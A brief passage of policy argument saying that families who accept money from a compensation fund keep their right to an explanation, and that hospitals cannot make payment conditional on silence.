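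Recovery may depend on a family suspecting that the stated reasons were false. A family that accepts money from the fund should therefore keep its right to an explanation, and no hospital should be able to make payment conditional on silence.
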